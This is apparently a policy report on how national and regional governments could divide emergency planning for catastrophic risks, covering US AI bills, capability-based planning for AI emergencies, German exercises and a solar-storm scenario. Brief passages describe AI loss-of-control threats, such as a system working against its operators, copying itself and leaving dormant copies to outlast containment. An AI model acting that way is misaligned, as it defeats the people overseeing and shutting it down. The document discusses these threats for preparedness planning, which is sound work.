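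None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act contained a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. A Senate draft reported in September would still have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed one of the December bills instead, California's emergency office would keep receiving reports and a federal regulator would gain the power to act on the cause.

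The two would still need a connection. The Commerce Department could stop a model, but it has no rescue teams and does not deal with state emergency managers every month as FEMA does. A different bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). That would put the power to stop a model in the department that contains FEMA, but the federal government's main team for testing AI models is at Commerce.

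In October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would contact AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

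Commerce, Homeland Security and the intelligence director could each plausibly claim to lead in an AI emergency. The President can name a lead agency once an incident begins, but there might be less time to settle who leads than there was during the anthrax attacks.

### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues think governments should ask what they must be able to do across many different AI emergencies and stop trying to predict which one is most likely, because experts disagree so widely. Defence planners have worked this way for decades, and the US Department of Homeland Security drew up a national list of capabilities in 2007. That list also shows how the method can go wrong, since 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it involved terrorism, which skewed the capabilities it contained.

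To avoid a similar bias, the researchers chose their scenarios by a fixed procedure:

1. They took four types of threat: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
2. For each type they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three such features give eight combinations, and they looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring the more severe.
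3. They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power", and collected 65 of them.
4. For each pair of capability and scenario, they asked whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3.

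A government can then rank the capabilities by whatever rule it prefers. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is relevant, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. If cutting off computing power would help in 20 of 28 scenarios but do severe harm in eight of those 20, its no-regret score would be 12/28, or 0.43. Under a "decisive only" rule, a capability would count only where it changed the course of the crisis without severe harm.

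In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except "decisive only". Under that rule, mobilising institutions scored just 0.04, while containing a model already in use scored highest, at 0.32. Coordination seems to help a little in most AI emergencies but rarely ends one.

Only one of the 13 rated capabilities looked easy to improvise. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could supply without preparation was 62 percent for loss of control. It was smaller for cyberattacks (36 percent) and biological attacks (38 percent), where existing institutions could do more. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once.

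These numbers are illustrative. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, whereas the full exercise would cover 1,820 pairs. They had no expert panel, so they did the rating themselves. They also assumed a generically competent government, so the ratings don't reflect the large differences between states such as Wyoming and California. The contrast between loss of control and the other threats is still plausible, because hospitals and cybersecurity agencies already deal with outbreaks and intrusions, while no public body has ever had to recapture an AI model.

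Mengesha and colleagues do not divide the capabilities between national and regional governments. In the United States, a rough division would follow from who owns the systems and employs the people:

| Capability | Likely supplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and verifying dangerous behaviour in a model | Developers and a national testing body | It takes access to the model and rare expertise |
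| Containing a model or cutting off its computing power | National government, through developers and cloud companies | The servers may be in several states or countries |
| Isolating power or communications networks | Companies and both levels of government | Companies run the networks, and federal and state bodies share their regulation |
| Mobilising institutions | Both levels | Each can give orders only to its own staff |
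| Joint action with other countries | National government | States do not conduct foreign policy |
| Restoring services and caring for people | Regions, with national money and supplies | They run or oversee most of the hospitals, police and shelters |

Regions would do little to stop an AI system, but they would provide most of the services that keep people alive in the meantime. Much of that work is the same as in any long power cut, so regions could prepare for it without waiting for agreement about AI.

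### Plans that fit together

AI companies have emergency plans, but these mostly cover prevention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set clear internal triggers for extra safeguards, but leave out how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. As with spillovers between regions, each company does too little to fund standby capacity or slow its work because everyone shares the benefits.

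His remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each developer, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and government agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Registry staff would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, a cloud company might plan to shut down a whole data centre while a state health department assumed that the patient records stored there would stay available, a conflict neither could find by reading only its own plan.

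Companies have reasons to resist filing detailed plans, which would expose their trade-offs and leave them less freedom than vague ones. Mengesha suggests rewarding good filings with easier access to government contracts, or making companies post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. A government could start by filing its own plans, without adopting either measure. States could do the same, and their plans would probably be the easiest to write because they cover familiar work.

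In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a report by Somani and colleagues on preparing for and responding to a loss of control over AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, it develops protocols for detecting an incident, escalating it to people with more authority and containing it. Cloud companies have a large role because they can monitor their machines for signs that an AI is copying itself and cut off the hardware it needs. Gruetzemacher notes the report's emphasis on preparing organisations and coordinating the many parties involved. A second RAND paper that year argued that governments should start such planning urgently and outlined how.

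States can leave the task of watching for copies of an AI system to the central unit. A cloud company may run data centres in a dozen states, and a dozen different monitoring rules would not help. Escalation has to involve the states, because at some point the people handling the incident must tell them that their hospitals or power supplies are at risk. If they wait until they are certain of the cause, the warning will probably come too late.

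### China's emergency plan

China includes AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need wide monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang and colleagues. The country's emergency law divides the work into four phases much like the American ones, except that monitoring and early warning are a separate phase. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same phases to companies offering generative AI and define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

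The guidelines are not binding, and China's AI rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so their proposal contains little guidance for a provincial hospital on managing without power.

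An early test came in 2026, when Chinese technology companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's computer. A national cybersecurity team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data, and central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. This was a minor problem compared with a catastrophe. It is also weak evidence about federations, because Beijing can give orders to local governments, while Washington could only try to persuade its own.

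### A separate body, or one more hazard?

The case for a single national body is strongest for loss of control over an AI system. Few people can judge whether a model is dangerous, a handful of companies would receive most of the government's orders, and the response capabilities seem to be of little use unless a government has nearly all of them. Fifty states could not each build a team with these capabilities, and they would compete for the same experts if they tried.

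The case for treating AI as one hazard among many is strongest when it comes to managing the consequences of an emergency. An epidemic that began with an AI-designed virus would still require vaccines, hospital beds and contact tracing, and the people providing them would not need to know how the virus was made. Early in a blackout, it might be unclear whether a storm, a foreign government or an AI system had caused it. State emergency managers could start work at once, while a body responsible only for AI might still be establishing whether it was responsible for the response. Germany faces a similar difficulty because it divides responsibility by cause.

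This favours splitting the work, with a national team dealing with the source and the existing system dealing with the consequences. But the two jobs can interfere with each other in a way they do not in a flood. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before the threat is gone restarts the emergency. An AI system working against its operators might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines and wait for the power to return. Suppose federal officials have cut the electricity to a district because of a data centre there, and a hospital on the same line has fuel for two more days. The state wants the power restored, but the federal team wants more time to search the servers.

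The two sides could make the conflict less likely by agreeing beforehand that critical hospitals get a separate power line or enough fuel for two weeks. If the conflict happened anyway, someone would have to decide when to reconnect the district, and US law does not yet make clear who.

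## How could a national catastrophic-risk unit be designed to fit regional responsibilities?

Many of the failures described so far began with an unsettled question, such as who sends the alert or who allocates the spare transformers. A central unit with no power over the regions can still get such questions settled, provided its design gives regions a reason to take part.

### A named owner for each risk and phase

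Benno Fritzen, former head of the Münster fire service, thinks Germany lacks clear responsibilities more than it lacks capabilities. In an interview in *LÜKEX 2026 mit Rekordbeteiligung* (Rettung. Feuer. Katastrophe., 2026), he pointed out that no rule determines who leads the many disaster units when an emergency crosses borders between federal states.

A public register could fill such gaps. It would have a row for each catastrophic risk and a column for each of the four phases, and each box would name one post, such as the head of the energy regulator or a state's health director. The person in that post would be accountable for the plan, even though many others would have to act. Good Ancestors Policy wants Australia to do something similar by specifying how "shared responsibility" applies to each type of catastrophe. If governments could not agree on a post, the central unit would take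 temporary responsibility and publish the disagreement.

The register would require little beyond officials' time, but a named owner may have neither the money nor the authority to do the job. In January 2026 an attack on a cable bridge in Berlin left about 100,000 people without electricity or heating for several days. Berlin has 37 authorities with disaster duties. Iris Spranger, the city's interior senator, said afterwards that each had to know its responsibility, but also that her department needed the authority to order preparations and check them. The register should therefore also list each owner's budget and legal powers, so that owners who lack them can report the gap before a catastrophe rather than be blamed afterwards.

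### A common risk assessment

Regions can compare their plans only if they plan for the same event. Switzerland's federal civil protection office (BABS) publishes a file on each hazard, which cantons can use as a shared basis for planning. Its drought file, *Gefährdungsdossier Trockenheit* (2026), covers past events, the factors that make a drought worse, several levels of severity, and one scenario with its effects.

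A central unit could ask every region the same factual questions, such as how many days each large hospital can run without the grid. The answers would be easier to compare than American self-assessments, in which states choose their own targets. National data can fill some of the gaps in what regions report. According to the OECD, Britain's National Situation Centre checks what data it holds on each national risk to find out what is missing. Poland expanded a COVID-19 system for tracking empty hospital beds so that it also monitors fuel reserves.

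Switzerland covers heatwaves in a separate file from drought, although drought often comes with high temperatures. Separate files make the analysis easier, but a unit should also test combinations of hazards. Eburn and Gissing warn that planners usually consider disasters one at a time. In January and February 1967, cyclones struck Western Australia, Queensland and New South Wales, and bushfires killed 62 people in Victoria and Tasmania.

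Answering the unit's questions would take time from regional staff who have little to spare, and a list of hospitals that are short of fuel would help a saboteur. Regional governments may also fear losing money or votes if they report honest figures. The unit could publish only national totals and keep the regional figures out of decisions on grants. Regional governments would probably then answer more honestly, but voters would be less able to tell whether their own region was ready.

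### Triggers that begin with an offer

The easiest first step in escalation is to convene officials. South Korea's national information system draws on many sources and triggers a meeting of the country's disaster headquarters, as it did for the 2017 Pohang earthquake. A central unit could agree on a similar trigger with the regions. If a forecast or a power cut passed a set level, national and regional officials would join a call within an hour, and the unit would offer every affected region the same help on terms already agreed.

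A national unit can sometimes send help at a set time of year, before a region has to ask for it. In 2022, other European Union countries sent firefighters to Greece before the wildfire season, so nobody in Greece had to admit that a fire was out of control before they came.

Gauges will not detect a catastrophe that nobody foresaw, so some triggers should depend on consequences, such as two regions losing power for 12 hours, whatever the cause. Eburn and Gissing argue that planning for a catastrophe must include preparing for plans to fail. The rules could therefore also cover a loss of contact. If the unit could not reach a regional government for six hours, it would send supplies as though the region had asked for them, without any transfer of command.

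Low triggers will cause false alarms, and after several false alarms, busy officials may send a junior colleague to the call. The unit should therefore start by offering help it can easily withdraw.

### Regional seats, without a veto

The UK's devolved governments complained that the central government treated them as departments or guests. Regions would get earlier access to the national unit's work if they had seats on its board and lent officials to its staff. Australia has few enough states and territories to give each one a seat, but the 50 American states would have to take turns.

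Joint bodies can also stall. A German federal-Länder working group on public shelters first met in November 2024, but in a parliamentary question that the federal government answered in July 2026, members of parliament complained that there was still no national plan (Bundesregierung, 2026). Germany had 1,967 public shelters in 2008 and has 579 now, none of them fit for use. But another joint working group has agreed on descriptions of more than 40 kinds of disaster unit. The difference is probably due to money, since a description costs almost nothing, while the head of the federal civil protection office put the cost of shelters at about €10 billion.

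Joint standards and exercises do not work without the regions, so regional members could vote on them, but they should not be able to block the unit's risk assessment. A region that disagreed could have its objections published with the assessment. Some regional governments would see this as a seat without real power and might send less senior people.

### Standards for equipment and data

In May and June 2024, floods struck Saarland, Rhineland-Palatinate and then southern Germany, and 17 districts declared a disaster. According to BBK's *Zusammenarbeit und Krisenvorbereitung* (2026), an issue of the federal civil protection office's magazine, other Länder were willing to help, but their resources were hard to compare. A Land that asked for a "water rescue platoon" could not be sure how many people would arrive or what they would bring.

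The shared catalogue addresses this by describing what a unit can do. Each entry sets a minimum output and a maximum number of people and vehicles, and units must be able to largely supply themselves for their first 36 hours. A unit for fighting vegetation fires, for example, must be able to attack a fire at four points and bring four vehicles that each carry at least 2,000 litres of water. It may have no more than seven vehicles and 22 people, because the receiving Land has to provide fuel, beds and parking.

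A request starts with the commander on the ground and goes through the Land's interior ministry to the joint situation centre, which passes it to the other Länder. They make offers, and the requesting Land chooses among them. The Länder therefore make every decision about sending or accepting crews, so the catalogue fits regional powers well.

The catalogue also has to list how many units of each type each Land has before it can serve as an inventory. The count has to allow for volunteers who belong to two organisations but can turn out for only one. In a national emergency, most Länder would keep some units at home, so even fewer would be available to others.

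Equipment is harder to standardise because fire engines last for decades. Baden-Württemberg coordinated a voluntary joint purchase of 69 fire engines for 57 towns and one company fire brigade, and raised its grant from €140,000 to €182,000 per vehicle for participants. The larger order also lowered the price. A national unit could offer regions a similar bonus for compatible equipment. But if every region bought the same model, one defect could put all the vehicles out of action. It would be safer to standardise plugs, hose couplings, radios and data formats, and let buyers choose the model.

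### Paying for benefits that cross borders

A state has little reason to pay for protection that mostly helps other states. Good Ancestors made two proposals to correct this in Australia's Disaster Ready Fund. The first is for the federal government to reserve at least 20 percent of the fund for national-level catastrophic risks and administer that share itself, so applicants would no longer need a state's support. Twenty percent would be up to A$40 million a year.

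The charity argues that the best flood and fire projects already have funding, so more money goes to the next best, while even the best projects for neglected risks may still be unfunded. This seems right, and a first serious plan for a solar storm probably adds more than another levee. The charity also suggests that spending on neglected risks could be over 1,000 times better value, but that figure depends on its very rough risk estimates and on comparisons from other fields.

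Reserving part of the fund would leave up to A$40 million a year less for floods and fires, which harm Australians every year. If there were few good bids, officials might fund poor ones to use up the money, so they should be able to carry it over. The law also limits the fund to natural hazards, and in practice the fund excludes pandemics, so the reserved share could pay for a plan for a solar storm but not for a nuclear war. As a partial remedy, the charity suggests giving eligible bids credit for also reducing other risks. For example, cleaner indoor air protects people from both bushfire smoke and airborne viruses.

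The second proposal is to multiply the score of a state's bid according to its benefits elsewhere. If these double the total benefit, the score doubles. Suppose South Australia applies for money to store spare transformers that would also fit its neighbours' grids, and competes with a levee that costs the same. The figures are invented:

| Bid | Score on home benefits | Benefit at home | Benefit elsewhere | Multiplier | Weighted score |
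|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | 80 | A$16 million | None | 1 | 80 |
| Spare transformers | 50 | A$10 million | A$10 million | 2 | 100 |

With the weighting, the transformers win instead of the levee, which is better for the country because they bring A$20 million of benefits rather than A$16 million. States would also have a reason to support bids with wide benefits, since the weighting would make those bids more likely to succeed.

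The weighting works less well when nearly all of a project's benefit falls outside the state that applies. In the earlier example, a catastrophe plan was worth 50 times as much to the country as to Tasmania. With a multiplier of 50, the plan would probably beat every other bid, but the fund usually pays no more than half of a project's cost. Tasmania would still pay A$500,000 for a benefit of A$200,000, so it would have no reason to apply. Such a plan needs funding from the reserved share, with the federal government paying all or nearly all of the cost.

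Large multipliers are also open to abuse. If the score includes factors such as project preparation, multiplying the whole score by 50 could push a badly prepared bid to the top. The multiplier should apply only to the part of the score that measures benefits. The central unit should estimate the spillovers, because applicants would exaggerate them.

The unit's budget needs separate protection, since voters hardly reward preparedness. A statute, funding for several years at a time and a director whose term outlasts an election would all help, but none of them guarantees funding, as the year-long halt to FEMA's mitigation grants showed. Long supply contracts and multi-year agreements with regions would add some security, because a government that wanted to cut the unit would have to break commitments to suppliers and regions. These commitments would also make it harder to close a unit that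 had become useless, so an independent audit every five years, with a vote in parliament on the result, seems a fair compromise.

### What exercises can and cannot improve

Germany's federal and Länder governments test their arrangements in a joint exercise called LÜKEX, which trains ministries and crisis staffs. The 2026 exercise simulated a heatwave with peaks of 45°C after five consecutive years of drought, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Vorbereitung auf die echte Krise*. The scenario was plausible, as heat had already killed more than 5,000 people in Germany that year by late July. More than 180 organisations took part, according to ntv's *Bundesweite Krisenübung zu außergewöhnlicher Hitze und Dürre* (2026).

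Preparation for the main exercise began in 2024 with a joint discussion of the scenario. By the end of 2025, individual organisations had held about 30 smaller exercises, and the planners used the results to design the main one. It ran from 4 to 6 November 2026 and also involved aid organisations, infrastructure operators and the armed forces (Möller 2026, *LÜKEX 26*). Preparing for two years takes considerable effort, but much of the benefit may come from it, because officials have to find out whom they would need to call.

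Only ten of the 16 Länder took part in LÜKEX 26, Germany's national drought and heatwave exercise, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nationale Krisenübung zu Dürre und Hitzewelle startet* (2026). A real drought would also affect the other six, but the federal government cannot order them to join. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, concluded that his Land's authorities were generally well prepared (StMI, *Herrmann zieht Bilanz zur LÜKEX 26*, 2026). He was judging his own officials, so this is weak evidence, and a list of what went wrong would be more useful.

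Exercises can clearly reveal gaps and introduce people to one another. It is much harder to show that they improve the response to a later catastrophe, because evaluations mostly rely on participants' accounts of what they learned, and governments that hold frequent exercises probably also prepare better in other ways.

In the OECD's 2022 survey of 27 countries, 68 percent had exercised their pandemic plans before COVID-19. They most often practised coordination within the national government and with regions, and decisions on national measures. Fewer than half practised explaining those measures to the public, and even fewer practised getting scientific advice. Of the countries that held exercises, only two fifths included ministers and fewer than a third included the head of government. Trade unions were the least represented group, though the OECD thinks they might have pointed out beforehand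 what front-line workers would face.

Most of the pandemic plans were designed for influenza, and some governments found them less useful against a different virus. An exercise can test whether people can carry out a plan, but it will not reveal that the plan is for the wrong disease unless somebody changes the scenario without warning.

Elected leaders may be the people who most need practice. Fritzen notes that German district heads and mayors take charge of disasters without having to prove they can, and he wants compulsory training. Belgium's national crisis centre already trains local officials, including mayors. Albrecht Broemme, a former head of Germany's federal relief agency, guesses that the emergency services do only about 20 percent of the work in a catastrophe and that civil servants, who practise far less, do the rest.

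Governments also neglect the lessons of exercises. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in October 2016, involved all four UK governments. The official report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. By June 2020 the UK government had completed work on only eight of them, partly because it had moved officials to prepare for a no-deal exit from the European Union. After FEMA's Hurricane Pam exercise in 2004, a lack of money delayed the follow-up work, and the plan was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck.

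Crimson Contagion, an American exercise that ran from January to August 2019, is a less clear case. It showed that federal agencies and states were confused about who was in charge of a pandemic response and how states should request supplies. The same confusion appeared in 2020, but the government had had only a few months to fix it.

Every exercise should end with a public list of actions, each with an owner, a deadline and a cost, and the central unit should report on progress every year. It could also set aside part of the exercise budget for follow-up. New Zealand has had a formal process for handling recommendations after real emergencies since 2014. Good Ancestors says emergency managers should refer problems they cannot fix to the regulators who can. A public list may tempt officials to write easier recommendations, so outside observers should help draft it.

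### A severe geomagnetic storm, phase by phase

A solar storm would test all of these arrangements at once. It begins when the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which takes between about 15 hours and several days to reach the Earth. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through the ground and into long power lines. Large transformers are not built for these currents, so they overheat and disturb the voltage, which can collapse across the grid. In March 1989, Québec's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, and six million people lost power for roughly nine hours.

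Power returned quickly because most of the equipment survived, as it did in Spain in 2025. A failure lasting weeks would require damage to many transformers or repeated failures to restart the grid, and engineers disagree about how likely that is. Good Ancestors suggests that extreme storms occur once every 100 to 1,000 years, which would mean a 3 to 26 percent chance over 30 years, but it admits that the historical record is poor.

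Suppose such a storm cuts power to three regions of a federation for several weeks. The work could be divided like this:

| Phase | Central unit | Regions | Grid operators | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Writes the scenario and asks the regulator for a protection standard | Require backup power at hospitals and waterworks | Protect the most exposed transformers | Electricity customers for the grid; regions for backup power, with national grants |
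| Preparedness | Drafts rules for sharing fuel and spare transformers; runs exercises | Test generators and list the sites that need power first | Buy spares and practise restarting the grid | The unit for exercises and the national fuel reserve; everyone else for their own staff and equipment |
| Response | Calls the regions together, sends fuel and arranges help from elsewhere | Run shelters, police and health services, and distribute the fuel | Protect equipment, then restart the grid | The national government for what it sends; regions for local services, with a cost share agreed beforehand |
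| Recovery | Applies the sharing rules and publishes a review | Help residents and repair public buildings | Replace transformers | Operators and their insurers for the grid; national government and regions for public losses |

Mitigation could fail for lack of money, because the regulator may refuse to let operators charge customers for protection against a storm that might not come for centuries. Technical fixes also have to be coordinated, because a device that blocks storm-induced current at one transformer can send more of it through another. This is a good reason to set a single standard for the whole grid instead of one for each region.

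**Preparedness** could fail because several plans rely on the same supplies. Suppose the three regions have 60 large hospitals, and each one's generators burn 200 litres of diesel an hour. Together they need 288,000 litres a day, or about ten tanker loads. Every hospital may have a contract for emergency deliveries, but if half of the contracts are with one company that owns four tankers, many of the deliveries will not arrive. No hospital can discover this from its own contract, but the unit could if the regions were willing to share the contracts. A legal duty to provide information would help most here.

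**The response** begins before any blackout. Forecasters can see the cloud leave the Sun, but they usually learn the direction of its magnetic field, which largely determines the damage, less than an hour before it arrives. At the first warning, the unit would call the regions, hospitals would fill their tanks, and grid operators would postpone maintenance to keep as many lines as possible in use. In the last hour, an operator might have to decide whether to switch off part of the grid to save its transformers. It will probably wait too long if it would be penalised for a needless blackout. The regulator should therefore set the conditions for a protective shutdown in advance and promise not to punish an operator that follows them.

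Most phone masts run out of battery within hours of a power failure. The unit would then follow the rule on silence and send fuel to agreed depots, where regional officials would decide which hospital or waterworks gets it. Crews from other regions would help at first, but the German standard requires them to supply themselves for only 36 hours. After that, they would need food and fuel from regions short of both. In an outage lasting weeks, the unit would have to supply the crews too.

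**Recovery** could fail if regions disagree about who gets the first spare transformers. The sharing rules might give priority to places where one transformer restores power to the most hospitals and waterworks. A thinly populated region would then wait longest, and its government might refuse to release its own spares. The national government should therefore own some spares. In many countries it could also requisition others from companies, since 20 of the 27 countries in the OECD survey reported having the authority to commandeer private resources in a crisis.

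If the national government paid for all the damage to the grid, operators would have less reason to protect it before the next storm. The government could instead lend operators the money for emergency repairs and recover it over several years, with better terms for those that had met the protection standard.

### The minimum version and a stronger one

Most of these steps need no new constitutional power. A national government could start with a few dozen staff under the head of government, and give them:

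- a public register of owners, complete for national departments and open to regions that agree to join;
- common scenarios, with a standard set of questions for regions to answer voluntarily;
- a capability catalogue and a yearly joint exercise with a public list of actions;
- a rule that offers help to every affected region at an agreed trigger;
- a reserved share of mitigation money, and a national stock of a few items that take a long time to make.

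Fritzen takes a similar view of Germany. He does not think it necessarily has to centralise responsibilities, which would require a constitutional amendment, but he wants the Länder to act in a harmonised way in certain emergencies. The minimum version relies on regions cooperating, and the fact that six Länder stayed out of LÜKEX suggests that this cooperation may be limited. If the unit recorded refusals, a few years of records would show which legal powers the country needed.

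A stronger version would begin with a duty to report stocks, plans and fuel contracts. The next step could be a statute protecting the unit's budget and its right to publish, followed by binding minimum standards, such as two weeks of backup power at large hospitals. The most intrusive addition would be a power to allocate scarce supplies that regions own. Some countries could do all this by ordinary law, but the constitutions of Germany and the United States restrict parts of it. The power to command a regional government that is still working should come last, if at all. In the storm, the national government would need fuel, transformers and information from the regions, but it could leave police, shelters and hospitals under regional control.
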